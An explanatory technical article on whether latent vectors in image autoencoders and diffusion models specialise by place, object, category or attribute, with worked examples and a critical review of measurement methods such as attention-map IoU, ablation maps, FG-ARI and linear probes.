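# Do image autoencoders and diffusion models dedicate latent vectors to particular objects and categories?

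## What is a latent vector in an image generator, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

A latent vector is a list of numbers that an image generator works with in place of pixels. It is called "latent", meaning hidden, because the numbers are inside the model and do not appear in the finished picture. Some generators use one latent vector per picture and others use thousands. The latent space is the set of all values that the vector, or the whole set of vectors, can take, and each encoded picture is a point in it. In *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, Schaerf (2024) distinguishes two ways of looking at these numbers. They can be seen as a code that the model turns into one image, or as a space that also contains all the points no existing image occupies.

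In most models, training rather than an engineer determines what each latent vector holds, yet some vectors end up with a recognisable function. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model that encodes a picture into 32 vectors. They found that copying a single vector from one photograph's code into another's could transfer the amount of background blur. A vector has specialised if it serves the same function across many pictures. The functions it can take on depend largely on how the model makes its vectors.

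### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder E turns a picture x into a much shorter list of numbers, z = E(x), and the decoder D must reconstruct the picture from z alone. The narrow point between the two networks is called the bottleneck. In a typical example from the textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026), a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shrinks from about 3.1 million numbers to about 12,000.

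Training needs no labels. The procedure runs a picture through both networks, measures how far the output differs from the original, and adjusts the weights of both so that the difference shrinks. This difference is the reconstruction loss, commonly the squared error summed over all pixels:

loss(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Because z is much shorter than x, the encoder cannot simply copy x into z. Lu argues that this constraint pushes it towards an orderly code, in which different directions hold different attributes. That may often happen, but the formula doesn't require it. The same textbook gives a counterexample in which a powerful enough encoder numbers the training pictures from 1 to N and a powerful enough decoder memorises which picture goes with each number, so the loss is zero. Picture 4,017 might be a dog and picture 4,018 a bridge, and the value halfway between them would decode to nonsense.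 The reconstruction loss can be low for any code from which the decoder can recover the picture, however the code divides the picture up. If vectors specialise, it is because of the architecture, the tightness of the bottleneck, the regularities of the training pictures, or an extra term in the loss.

One such extra term defines the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Here the encoder computes a small cloud of possible codes for each picture, with a mean μ and a spread σ for every number. The model draws a random point from the cloud, z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is standard random noise, and the decoder has to work from that point. Training maximises

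average of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the picture well. In the second, q(z | x) is the picture's cloud, p(z) is a fixed bell curve centred on zero, and the KL divergence measures how far the cloud is from that curve. The penalty keeps the clouds broad and close together, so a slightly shifted z has to decode to nearly the same image, and numbering the pictures no longer works well. This makes the latent space smoother, but it doesn't determine what information each vector holds.

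The vector-quantised autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, takes another route. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, gave the model a codebook, a learned list of K vectors e₁ to e_K, and let it replace every encoder output z by the nearest entry:

z_q = eₖ, where k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

A picture thus becomes a list of whole numbers, the indices k. Choosing the nearest entry is a discontinuous step, so the usual training signal cannot pass through it. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copied the signal from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. Two more loss terms pull the codebook entries and the encoder outputs towards each other. In their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model turned each picture of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32-by-32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512 entries. The raw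 pixels take about 42.6 times as many bits as the codes, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Each code in the ImageNet model covers a patch four pixels wide, so a codebook entry is more likely to represent something like "dark, smooth, slightly grainy" than "street". Lu's example of an entry that stands for blurry night-time street scenes illustrates the principle of a codebook as a visual vocabulary, but it probably doesn't describe the entries in this model.

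### Grids and sequences

That last point depends on how the latent vectors are laid out. Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality*, distinguish an image-like code, which is a smaller picture with a feature vector at every pixel, from a vector code, which has no spatial extent. The vectors of an image-like code are grid latents. The top-left vector mainly describes the top-left patch of the picture, and the next vector describes the patch beside it. A model with grid latents can record where things are by putting their features in the corresponding cells. Each vector's place is fixed from the start, so the model doesn't have to learn it during training.

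Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*, removed the grid. Their 1D tokenizer, TiTok, encodes a picture of, for example, 256 by 256 pixels into a short sequence of vectors, called tokens, that have no assigned position in the picture.

1. The model cuts the picture into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector.
2. It adds 32 further vectors, the latent tokens. These are learned, and they start out the same for every picture.
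3. All 288 vectors pass through a transformer, a network built on attention. In each layer every vector forms a query, compares it with a key from every other vector, and takes in a weighted average of what the others hold, with most weight on the best matches. A latent token can in this way gather information from any patch, near or far.
4. The model throws the 256 patch vectors away, keeps the 32 latent tokens, and replaces each by the nearest of 4,096 codebook entries.
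5. The decoder, another transformer, receives the 32 tokens together with 256 copies of one blank vector, one for each patch that it has to fill in.

A choice among 4,096 entries takes 12 bits, so the 32 tokens for a whole picture take 384 bits, or 48 bytes. Earlier grid models commonly used 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens for a picture of the same size. Yu and colleagues report an rFID of 2.21 for the 32 tokens, against 2.28 for a well-trained grid model with 256. rFID measures the distance between the statistics of the original images and those of the reconstructions, and lower is better. TiTok first learned to predict that same grid model's codes, and its decoder was then trained on pixels, which lowered the rFID from 5.48. Freeing the tokens from the grid also helped under a plainer training scheme, where a 64-token version that kept patch vectors as its code had an rFID of 15.58, against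 5.15 with free tokens.

TiTok's 48 bytes cannot hold a whole photograph, so its decoder supplies much of the image from what it learned in training. rFID does not reveal this because, as Khungurn and colleagues point out, scores of this kind compare whole sets of images and ignore whether each reconstruction resembles its original. Lao Beyer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a tokenizer with one token per image would need a decoder that was itself an image generator. Van den Oord and colleagues had already come close to this by compressing frames from a simulated 3D environment into three codes, 27 bits in all. The layout of the room survived, but the decoder made up the textures. So if changing one vector alters a dog's fur, that vector may hold little more than "dog", with the decoder supplying the fur.

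A quantised token has both a position in the sequence and a value, and either could carry a stable meaning. For example, the twelfth token might have codebook entry 3,071 as its value. Position 12 might always control the lighting, or entry 3,071 might mean "fur" in any position. Lao Beyer and colleagues studied positions, and a dedicated latent vector is ordinarily a position that keeps the same role while its value changes from picture to picture.

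### Diffusion models and their several latent spaces

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the notation of Khungurn and colleagues, training mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε to give xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where the share of picture αₜ falls and the share of noise σₜ rises with the step t. The network receives xₜ and predicts the noise. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss as ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Large shapes form in the early, noisy steps and details in the late ones. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the variant behind Stable Diffusion, in which a separate autoencoder first compresses the picture into a code and the diffusion process runs on that code. Text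 enters through cross-attention. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it, each location of the image forms a query and draws information from the vectors of the prompt.

An autoencoder has one bottleneck, and it is clear what its latent space is. A diffusion model gives no such clear answer. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, goes through the candidates and tries out several of them by adding noise or a foreign embedding. Her verdicts rest on a few example images, so they are impressions more than measurements. Writers use "latent space" for at least these five things:

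- The starting noise. Any random draw leads to a sensible picture, but in Schaerf's trials a modest shift soon led to a quite different one, and the noise affected only the composition.
- The autoencoder's code, for instance a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. This is the "latent" in latent diffusion. Schaerf likens decoding it to unpacking a JPEG.
- The narrowest layer of the U-Net, the hourglass-shaped network that predicts the noise in many diffusion models. Its activations go by the name of h-space. Schaerf's earlier essay gives a usual size of 1,280 by 8 by 8, or 81,920 numbers, with a new set at every denoising step. Skip connections carry other information around this layer, so it is a narrow point and yet no true bottleneck.
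- The tokens of a transformer. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use a transformer where older ones had a U-Net, and there the internal vectors of any layer may get the name.
- The text embedding, one vector for each word or piece of a word in the prompt. A separate, frozen language model computes it. Strictly it is that model's latent space, though it has a strong influence on the picture.

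A claim such as "the model's latent space has a place for dogs" could be true of one of these and false of the other four. For the U-Net and the transformer, the claim must also specify the denoising step and, unless it is about the narrowest layer, the layer.

### Four kinds of specialisation

A latent vector can specialise in four ways: by place, object, category or attribute. A vector that specialises by place encodes a fixed part of the frame, whatever appears there. One that specialises by object encodes the same object wherever it appears in the frame. Some researchers build models for this purpose, with vectors called slots that compete for pixels. A vector that specialises by category encodes a class of things, such as dogs, and one that specialises by attribute encodes a property of the whole image, such as blur or lighting.

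Suppose we have four pictures of an animal on a lawn. Two show a dog at dusk, once on the left and once on the right. The other two show a cat at noon, in the same two positions. A model encodes each picture into two vectors, A and B. The table shows what A and B might hold if A specialised in each of the four ways.

| A's specialisation | Dog left | Dog right | Cat left | Cat right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
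| Place (left half) | A: dog; B: lawn | A: lawn; B: dog | A: cat; B: lawn | A: lawn; B: cat |
| Object (the animal) | A: dog, at left; B: lawn | A: dog, at right; B: lawn | A: cat, at left; B: lawn | A: cat, at right; B: lawn |
| Category (species) | A: dog; B: left | A: dog; B: right | A: cat; B: left | A: cat; B: right |
| Attribute (light) | A: dusk; B: dog, at left | A: dusk; B: dog, at right | A: noon; B: cat, at left | A: noon; B: cat, at right |

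The rows differ across all four pictures, but they look almost the same if we keep only the two with the animal on the left. In the place row, A holds the dog and then the cat, and B holds lawn both times. The object row is the same, except that A also holds the animal's position, which never changes. Someone who saw only these two pictures would conclude that A follows the animal, when it may just as well cover the left half of the frame. This mistake is easy to make with real photographs, because people tend to put the subject in the middle.

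Category and attribute are harder to distinguish, because even all four pictures together are not enough. Whether A encodes species or light, it is the same for both dogs, the same for both cats, and different between the two groups. The model need not separate species from light either, because dogs and dusk always appear together in this set. A single value can encode both, and the decoder can learn to draw a dim lawn whenever it draws a dog. Only a fifth picture, a dog at noon, would force a difference between the two.

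If the same dog, Rex, posed for both dog pictures, A might encode Rex or dogs in general, and one would need a picture of a second dog to find out. Testing only whether the species can be worked out from A would not distinguish an object vector from a category or attribute vector, because the answer is yes in all three rows. Even in the attribute row, the species can be inferred from the dusk. To separate these possibilities, researchers need pictures in which place, object, category and attribute vary independently.

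A fifth possibility is that the vectors don't specialise at all. Ignoring the light, suppose each vector is a single number. Species is +1 for dog and −1 for cat, and position is +1 for left and −1 for right. A is species plus position, and B is species minus position. The codes (A, B) are then (2, 0) for the dog on the left, (0, 2) for the dog on the right, (0, −2) for the cat on the left and (−2, 0) for the cat on the right. A decoder can recover everything, since species is half of A plus B and position is half of A minus B, so the reconstruction loss is as low as in the category row. But A is 0 for both the dog on the right and the cat on the left, so A alone can't distinguish them.

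### Regions and directions

People who discuss latent vectors use "region" in two largely unrelated senses. An image region is a set of pixels in a picture, such as the left half or the outline of a cat. A latent region is a set of neighbouring points in the latent space. The claim that a vector "covers a region" in the first sense means that the vector specialises in a place or an object. The claim that "dogs occupy a region" in the second sense means that the codes of dog pictures lie close together, wherever the dogs are in the pictures.

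Both senses apply in a model that uses vector quantisation. Each encoder output is assigned to its nearest codebook entry, which divides the latent space into K latent regions, one around each entry. In the model of van den Oord and colleagues, all 1,024 cells of the grid share the same 512 entries. A vector's cell determines its image region, while its entry, which can appear in any cell, determines its latent region. A vector can therefore correspond to one corner of the picture while its values vary with texture.

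A direction is an arrow in the latent space. Unlike a latent region, it has no location, so the same arrow can be applied from many starting points. A common way to find one, which Schaerf describes, is to collect codes of images that are mainly blue and codes of images that are not, fit a flat boundary between the two groups, and take the arrow n at right angles to that boundary. Adding some amount a of n to any code, z′ = z + a·n, should give a bluer picture. Such an arrow is also a vector in mathematics, and writers do speak of a "smile vector" or a "concept vector", but it is not a latent vector in the sense of one of the lists into which the model encodes an image.

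In the toy set's sum-and-difference code, all of these are distinct. On a plot of A against B, the two dog pictures lie on one side of the line A + B = 0 and the two cat pictures on the other, so each species has its own latent region. Moving in the direction (1, 1) turns a cat into a dog without changing its position in the picture. Someone who found either the region or the direction could correctly report that the code separates dogs from cats, even though neither A nor B is a dog vector.

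## How can one tell whether a latent vector is tied to an object, a category or a place?

The toy code for dogs and cats specified what A and B held, but researchers have to infer the role of a trained model's vectors from measurements over many pictures. Some measurements concern location, such as which patches a vector takes information from or which pixels change when it is removed. These can distinguish a vector tied to a place from one tied to an object, provided that the objects vary in position across the test pictures. Other measurements compare the vector's values across classes of pictures. These help show whether the vector is tied to a category or attribute, but most of them don't account for where anything is in the frame.

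### Attention maps

A token's attention map shows its attention weight for each patch of the picture. If the map covers the dog wherever the dog is, the token may well represent the dog.

To put a number on this, researchers compare the map M with the true outline S of the object. The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

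IoU(M, S) = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|

The score ranges from 0 for masks that do not overlap to 1 for identical masks. Attention weights are continuous, so a map needs a cut-off to become a mask. In *COMiT* (2026), which introduces a 1D tokenizer of that name, researchers at the University of Bern and EPFL kept the 30% of locations with the highest weights in each map. They scored the resulting masks on 200 pictures with one prominent object each.

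The cut-off limits the possible score. If the mask always covers a share Q of the frame and the object covers a share f, the IoU is at most min(Q, f) / max(Q, f). The Bern and EPFL researchers also tested photographs with several objects, where the median large object covered 12.73% of the frame. A 30% mask could score at most 0.42 on an object of that size, even if the token followed it perfectly. They therefore used 10% masks, which can exceed an IoU of 0.5 on objects that cover between 5% and 20% of the frame. The median medium-sized object covered only 1.33% of the frame, which limited the IoU to 0.13, and every model in the test located fewer than a tenth of the medium-sized objects. Because the mask size explains this failure, the result is not evidence about the tokens.

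What a map shows also depends on which half of the autoencoder it comes from. An encoder map shows which patches the token takes information from. The maps in *COMiT* come from the decoding stage and show which parts of the picture the token influences. A token could take information only from the patches showing a dog and still influence the whole picture, or the reverse.

Neither kind of map shows what information passes along the connection. After the first layer, each patch's vector already contains contributions from other patches, so a token with all its weight on the dog's patch might receive information about the lighting of the whole scene.

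### Choosing the best of 256

A model with 256 tokens gives 256 maps for every picture, any of which could be compared with the object. *COMiT* computes the IoU for every token and keeps the highest. It calls the result an oracle diagnostic because the choice depends on the object's true outline, which the model never sees. Extra tokens can raise this score but never lower it, so the paper's comparison with another tokenizer includes only models with 256 tokens.

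Equal numbers make the comparison fairer, but they don't show how high the score would be if no token responded to the object. Suppose an object fills a square that covers 30% of the frame, so its side is √0.30, or about 0.548 of the frame's width. A second square of the same size, whose position doesn't depend on the picture, is off sideways by a tenth of the frame's width. The overlap is 0.448 × 0.548 = 0.245 of the frame and the union is 0.60 − 0.245 = 0.355, so the IoU is about 0.69. On photographs with the subject near the middle, a single fixed mask can score well.

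A large set of fixed masks can do well even when the subject is not in the middle. Suppose the same square object can lie anywhere in the frame, and fixed squares are spread evenly over its possible positions. With one square in the centre, the worst-case IoU is 0.21. The best of 16 squares scores at least 0.59, and the best of 256 scores at least 0.90. Real objects vary in size and aren't square, so real fixed masks would score lower. Still, a set of tokens each tied to one place could reach a respectable best-of-256 score even if no token follows an object.

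The mean IoU of 0.53 for the base version of *COMiT* is therefore hard to interpret alone. *COMiT* compares it with a version trained on whole pictures without smaller crops, which reached 0.34 under the same rule, so the rule cannot fully explain the gap. But compact maps tied to fixed places would also score higher than diffuse ones, and comparing two trained models does not rule out that explanation.

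They also counted the tokens that best matched at least one object, and found 134 of the 256 in the base version and 127 in the version without crops. Tokens tied to places would give a similar spread, because objects appear in different places.

One better baseline is to score each object against the 256 maps that the same model computed for a different picture. This keeps the number, sizes and shapes of the masks and their tendency towards the centre, but removes any information about the object's own picture. The IoU that remains is what selection alone produces, so only the excess over it counts as evidence that the maps respond to the object.

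Another control is to choose the token on one set of pictures and score it on another. If token 40 is dedicated to the main object, it should score highest again on new pictures, even though their outlines were not used to choose it. *COMiT* chose the layer using 13 pictures that it then left out of the test, but it still chose the token afresh for each object.

The most direct control is to move the object, for example by shifting the crop, and check whether the same token's map moves with it.

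### Attention variance

Another approach drops the outlines and asks only whether a token's map changes from picture to picture. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MoETok*, a study of 1D tokenizers, gave this a formula. Let A be a token's attention map for one picture, with weights that add up to 1, and let U be the uniform map, which has the same weight on every patch. Then

V = Var(A) / ( Var(A) + ‖mean(A) − U‖² )

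Var(A) is the average squared distance between the token's map for one picture and its mean map over all pictures. The other term in the denominator is the squared distance between that mean map and the uniform one, which is large if the token consistently gives some patches more weight than others.

An example with four patches is enough to show how V behaves. In it, three tokens each put all their weight on a single patch in any given picture.

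| Where the token attends | Mean map | Var(A) | Squared distance from uniform | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Patch 1 in half the pictures, patch 2 in the rest | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Each patch in a quarter of the pictures | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, every map differs from the mean by ½ in two patches, which gives ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The mean differs from uniform by ¼ in all four patches, which gives 4 × 1/16 = 0.25. V is then 0.5 / 0.75.

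The two terms in the denominator add up to the average squared distance of the token's maps from the uniform map. V is therefore the share of a token's selectivity that changes with the picture, and it does not depend on how strong that selectivity is. A token that alternates between (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25) is hardly selective, but its V is 1 because its mean map is exactly uniform. A token with a uniform map for every picture would give 0/0, and Guo and colleagues set V to 0 in that case.

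A high V shows that attention depends on the image, but not that it follows objects. A token that always attends to the brightest patch, or to the largest stretch of sky, will have a high V if the position of that region varies between images. A token that does follow objects can have a low V if the objects rarely change position. Suppose a token always attends to the main object, which is on patch 1 in 90% of the pictures and on patch 2 in the other 10%. Var(A) is then 0.18, the squared distance from uniform is 0.57, and V is only 0.24, so the test would class this token with those tied to places.

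Guo and colleagues partly addressed the dependence on the dataset by computing V on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet and 30,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and comparing the values token by token. Across ten tokenizers, the correlations ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. Which tokens vary most is therefore a fairly stable property of a model, though we can't tell from this what those tokens respond to.

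They averaged each token's V over all encoder layers and called the token a Content token if the average exceeded 0.5 and a Detail token otherwise. V measures only movement, so this criterion does not establish that a token encodes content or detail. The average can also hide a change in a token's role. In a 12-layer encoder, a token with V = 0.9 in the first six layers and 0.1 in the last six averages 0.5, although its attention is nearly fixed by the time it reaches the bottleneck.

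### Ablation maps

An ablation map measures a vector's effect on the finished picture. The procedure encodes a picture, replaces token k with zeros, decodes again, and records how far each pixel p has moved:

Δₖ(p) = ‖x̂(p) − x̂₋ₖ(p)‖

Here x̂ is the reconstruction from all tokens and x̂₋ₖ is the reconstruction without token k. Removing a token is an intervention, so it gives more direct evidence of what the decoder uses than an attention map does. Guo and colleagues averaged such maps over 50,000 pictures and compared them with the attention maps of the same tokens. *TrackTok* (Pham, Wewer and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to autoencoders for short video clips.

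Redundancy can hide a token's role. If two tokens both encode "dog", removing either one leaves the dog in the image, and both tokens' maps stay blank. Removing tokens in pairs would reveal this, but with 256 tokens there are 32,640 pairs to test.

Replacing a vector with zeros also gives the decoder an unusual input. The decoder of a quantised tokenizer has only ever received codebook entries, so part of the damage may come from using a value that was absent from training. Lao Beyer and colleagues avoided this by substituting other entries from the codebook. For one position at a time, they tried all 4,096 entries and kept the one that changed the picture most. This search finds the largest effect that a position can have, which may be far from its usual effect. Substituting the entries that the same position takes in other pictures, and averaging the changes, would come closer to the usual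 effect.

Differences in colour are also a poor measure of differences in meaning. A token for lighting changes every pixel, while a token that turns a grey cat into a grey dog may barely change most of them. Guo and colleagues found that removing a Content token barely altered the reconstruction, even though a classifier depended most on these tokens.

If a token's map, averaged over many pictures, is a small, clear spot, the token acts on the same part of the frame every time. A diffuse average may mean that the token follows an object that appears in different places, or that it controls something like brightness, which affects the whole frame in every picture. Maps for individual pictures can separate these cases, since they are compact in the first and cover the frame in the second. Pham and colleagues show both kinds of map and treat the averages as a qualitative diagnostic only.

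### Token purity and the adjusted Rand index

To compare all tokens with all objects at once, Pham and colleagues assigned each pixel to the token whose removal changed it most. This divides the image into regions, at most one per token, but ignores how much the tokens' effects differ. If removing one token changes a pixel by 0.10 and removing another changes it by 0.09, the whole pixel is assigned to the first token.

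Token purity is the percentage of object pixels that belong to the main object of their token. If token k owns n(k, o) pixels of object o, and the objects have N pixels in all,

purity = (1/N) · Σₖ maxₒ n(k, o)

Purity falls when one token covers parts of two objects, but it doesn't fall when many tokens share one object. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, penalises both. It looks at pairs of pixels and asks whether the two groupings, by object and by token, agree about which pixels belong together:

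ARI = (S − E) / ( (A + B)/2 − E ), with E = A·B / P

A is the number of pixel pairs in the same object, B the number in the same token, S the number that share both, and P the total number of pairs. E is the value of S expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The foreground version, FG-ARI, uses only pixels that belong to objects.

If two objects have 8 pixels each, and each object is split evenly among four tokens of its own, every token covers 2 pixels of a single object and purity is 100%. For the ARI, each object contains 28 pairs of pixels, so A = 56. Each of the eight tokens contains one pair, so B = 8, and all of these pairs lie within an object, so S = 8. The 16 pixels form P = 120 pairs, so E = 56 × 8 / 120 = 3.73. The ARI is (8 − 3.73) / (32 − 3.73), or about 0.15. If every pixel had its own token, purity would still be 100%, but the ARI would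 be 0.

Tokens can therefore have high purity even if each covers only a fragment of an object. In the comparison by Pham and colleagues, two older tokenizers had purities of 83% and 85% but FG-ARI scores below 7 out of 100. Purity is also automatically 100% in any frame with only one annotated object. FG-ARI is flawed in such frames too, because it is 0 whenever the object is split, even if only one pixel is separated from the rest.

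Another limitation of FG-ARI is that it ignores the background. The table places the same two objects in a frame of 64 pixels, with a dog on the left and a cat on the right. It also reports the mean best overlap (mBO), which does include background pixels. mBO takes the highest IoU that any token reaches for each object and averages these values over the objects.

| How the tokens divide the frame | Purity | FG-ARI | mBO |
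|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens per object, others for the background | 100% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| One token per object, others for the background | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| One token for the left half, one for the right half | 100% | 1 | 0.25 |
| One token for the whole frame | 50% | 0 | 0.125 |

The left-half and right-half tokens are tied only to place, yet they get a perfect FG-ARI. This can be detected with mBO here, but not if the animals filled their halves of the frame. mBO also counts only the best match among many, so it needs the same baseline as the attention maps.

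Movement is a more reliable test. If the dog and the cat swap sides in a second frame, the place tokens' FG-ARI, computed over both frames together, falls from 1 to −0.03. Tokens that each followed one animal would still score 1.

Pham and colleagues compute FG-ARI over whole videos, but their models encode a video in clips of four frames, and a token's identity doesn't carry over from one clip to the next. A separate procedure links tokens between clips if their vectors are similar and their regions are close, and it can then merge whole tracks. The video score therefore measures the tokens and the linking procedure together. For each main tokenizer, the researchers searched 48,600 combinations of settings on the training videos and tested the best one on 210 other videos. They didn't repeat the search for an ablated version of their own model. It used the full model's settings, which may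 have lowered its score.

### Differences between class means

Location tests can show that a token follows the animal without revealing whether it encodes the animal's species. For categories and attributes, Lao Beyer and colleagues compared the average vector at each token position between classes of pictures. Let μⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the mean of the vectors at position k over all pictures in class j. The score of position k for a given division of the pictures into classes is

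g⁽ᵏ⁾ = ‖ Varⱼ( μⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ ) ‖

This is the variance of position k's mean vector across the classes, reduced to one number. It is near zero if the mean is the same in every class, and large if the means are far apart. A position with a much larger value than the rest may encode the attribute that defines the classes.

The researchers described each class in words and used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture, to assign every ImageNet picture to the best match. The score measures agreement with CLIP, not with human labels. If CLIP tends to label close-ups of birds "blurred background", a position that encodes birds will score well for blur. Even with perfect labels, a position that encodes one property would score well for another wherever the two occur together, as dogs and dusk did in the four toy pictures.

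The sum-and-difference code from the toy example shows another limit. At both A and B, the class mean is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so both positions score equally high for species, although neither is a species vector. If the classes are left and right instead, the means are again +1 and −1, with the signs reversed at B. One can call a position dedicated only if it scores high for one attribute and low for the others, and the other positions score low for that attribute. Lao Beyer and colleagues did compare positions, and for several attributes, only a few stood out.

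The score can also miss a position that separates the classes perfectly. If a position is +1 for half the dogs, −1 for the other half, and 0 for every cat, both class means are 0 and so is the score.

Chance can have the opposite effect and make a position seem tied to a class when it is not. If the values at a position have a variance of σ² within each class, and each class has n pictures, the class means will have a variance of about σ²/n even when the classes are meaningless. This is negligible for classes of thousands of pictures, but it may not be for a rare class at a highly variable position. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing the score shows how much of the score is due to chance.

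### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the vectors of a frozen model. If it can name the species, the vectors contain information about the species in an easily readable form. To find out how much a single token contributes, Guo and colleagues trained a probe on all the tokens together, froze it as well, and then masked one token at a time:

score of token k = accuracy with all tokens − accuracy without token k

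The drop measures how much this probe relied on the token, not how much information the token contains. If several tokens hold the same information, the probe may perform nearly as well without any one of them, and all their scores will be low. A large drop also does not show that only that token holds the information, since a probe can come to depend on one of several sources.

Separate probes on groups of tokens can reveal such overlap. In one model with 256 tokens, a probe on the two Content tokens alone was right 67.0% of the time and a probe on the other 254 was right 67.7% of the time, so both groups held a great deal of class information.

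The result also depends on how the probe reads the tokens. *COMiT* tested three probes on the same frozen tokens in a task with 100 classes. A probe that first averaged all the tokens was right 6.4% of the time. One that kept them in order and applied a single linear layer reached 71.7%, and a small attention network reached 82.9%. A low score may therefore mean only that the probe was too simple or discarded the order of the tokens.

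One must also choose where in the model to attach the probe. Guo and colleagues' group probes read the average of the encoder's final states, before quantisation, while their standard probe reads the quantised tokens in order. With all 256 tokens of what appears to be the same model, group probing reaches 69.8% accuracy and the standard probe 48.7%. The two probes combine the tokens differently, so quantisation may not account for the whole gap. But the decoder receives only the quantised tokens, and class information that is readable before quantisation may be partly lost from the latent vectors.

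A probe needs its own controls. Training it on shuffled labels shows how much it can learn by memorising, and training it on the outputs of an untrained encoder shows how much it can predict from the picture's raw colours and shapes. Neither control detects whether the probe is recognising dogs by their usual surroundings.

The test pictures have to show objects outside their usual combinations. *COMiT* does this with photographs that contain exactly two categories of object. The training and test pictures share the same categories but no pairs of categories, so a probe that had learned to recognise a familiar pair as a unit would fail on the new pairs. The paper applies the test to the whole sequence of tokens, but it would also suit a single token. For example, if a token that seems to encode dogs actually encodes lawns, it would not predict dogs accurately in pictures taken indoors.

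## Do an autoencoder's vectors follow objects or fixed places in the image?

### Grid latents

In a model with grid latents, the architecture largely ties each vector to a fixed place in the image, even before training. The autoencoder of Flux, a family of text-to-image models, is typical. Its encoder consists mostly of convolutions, small filters that the network slides across the picture and applies the same way everywhere. Some layers skip positions, which shrinks the picture by a factor of 8 in each direction over the whole encoder. The encoder therefore computes the vector in row i and column j from an area centred near pixel (8i, 8j), and the next vector from an area 8 pixels further on. If a dog moves 8 pixels to the right, the features that describe it move one cell to the right, into a different vector.

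The areas overlap, however, so no vector is confined to its own patch. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, calculated how far information can travel through Flux's convolutions. Through the convolutions alone, a latent vector can receive information from an area 217 pixels wide and can influence an area 536 pixels wide in the decoded image. An attention layer in the middle of the network removes these limits.

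To find out how much of this reach the network uses, they changed a single pixel slightly and measured how much each latent vector changed. They then changed a single vector and measured how much each pixel changed. In images of 256 by 256 pixels, half of the effect lay within about 33 pixels of the centre for the encoder and 16 for the decoder, and 90% lay within 129 and 105 pixels. Each vector is therefore linked strongly to the pixels around its own patch and weakly to much of the rest of the image.

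The tail causes problems in image editing. People often replace part of a picture by blending two sets of latents under a mask, as if each vector were a large pixel. Bradbury and Zhong found that this leaves halos along the edge of the mask and can shift colours far away from it. In one of their probes, a small patch of the decoded picture also depended on several separate clusters of vectors elsewhere in the grid, which they attribute to repeated structure in the image. So a vector can slightly affect distant parts of the picture, but it mainly affects its own patch, whatever appears there.

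The individual numbers within a grid latent's vectors can have their own roles. A channel consists of the numbers at the same position in every cell's vector. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that adding a constant to one channel across the whole grid shifts the decoded picture's colours in a consistent direction. This held for autoencoders trained from scratch for the study and for the pretrained ones of Flux and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Larger shifts also changed the shapes in the picture, so these channels carry spatial information as well as colour. In such a model, each vector mostly corresponds to a place in the image, and some of the numbers within it partly correspond to an attribute such as colour.

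### ALIT: adding tokens over repeated passes

A 1D tokenizer has no grid, so its tokens could in principle settle on objects. Duggal, Isola and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Length Image Tokenization via Recurrent Allocation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reported evidence that they do. Their model, ALIT, resembles TiTok but processes each picture several times:

1. A pretrained grid autoencoder turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of codes.
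2. A transformer takes in the 256 grid vectors together with 32 latent tokens, and updates both.
3. A decoder tries to reproduce the original grid codes from the latent tokens alone. The model can leave out of later passes any grid vectors that the decoder already reproduces well.
4. The model adds 32 new tokens, and the same transformer processes the grid vectors, the old tokens and the new ones together. After eight passes, the picture has 256 tokens.

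The old tokens change in every pass. When there are only 32, together they must represent the whole picture. As more are added, each can represent a smaller part. The training objective is to reconstruct the picture, with a loss for realism added late, and it contains no information about where objects are.

The evidence comes from attention maps in the seventh of the decoder's eight layers. In one picture, several tokens had broad maps after the first pass. After the eighth pass, their maps were much narrower and covered the eyes, a locket and the floor. In photographs from COCO, one token's map covered a zebra, another's covered a bicycle symbol painted on a lane, and a person and a frisbee had separate tokens. In another example, a single map covered two plants, which looks more like grouping by category than by object.

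Duggal and colleagues also compared the maps with the outlines in ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with segmented objects. They tested six fixed thresholds, and the mean IoU ranged from 0.251 to 0.578, with the highest value coming from masks that kept the top 40% of a map's attention. Choosing the threshold separately for each picture raised the mean to 0.718.

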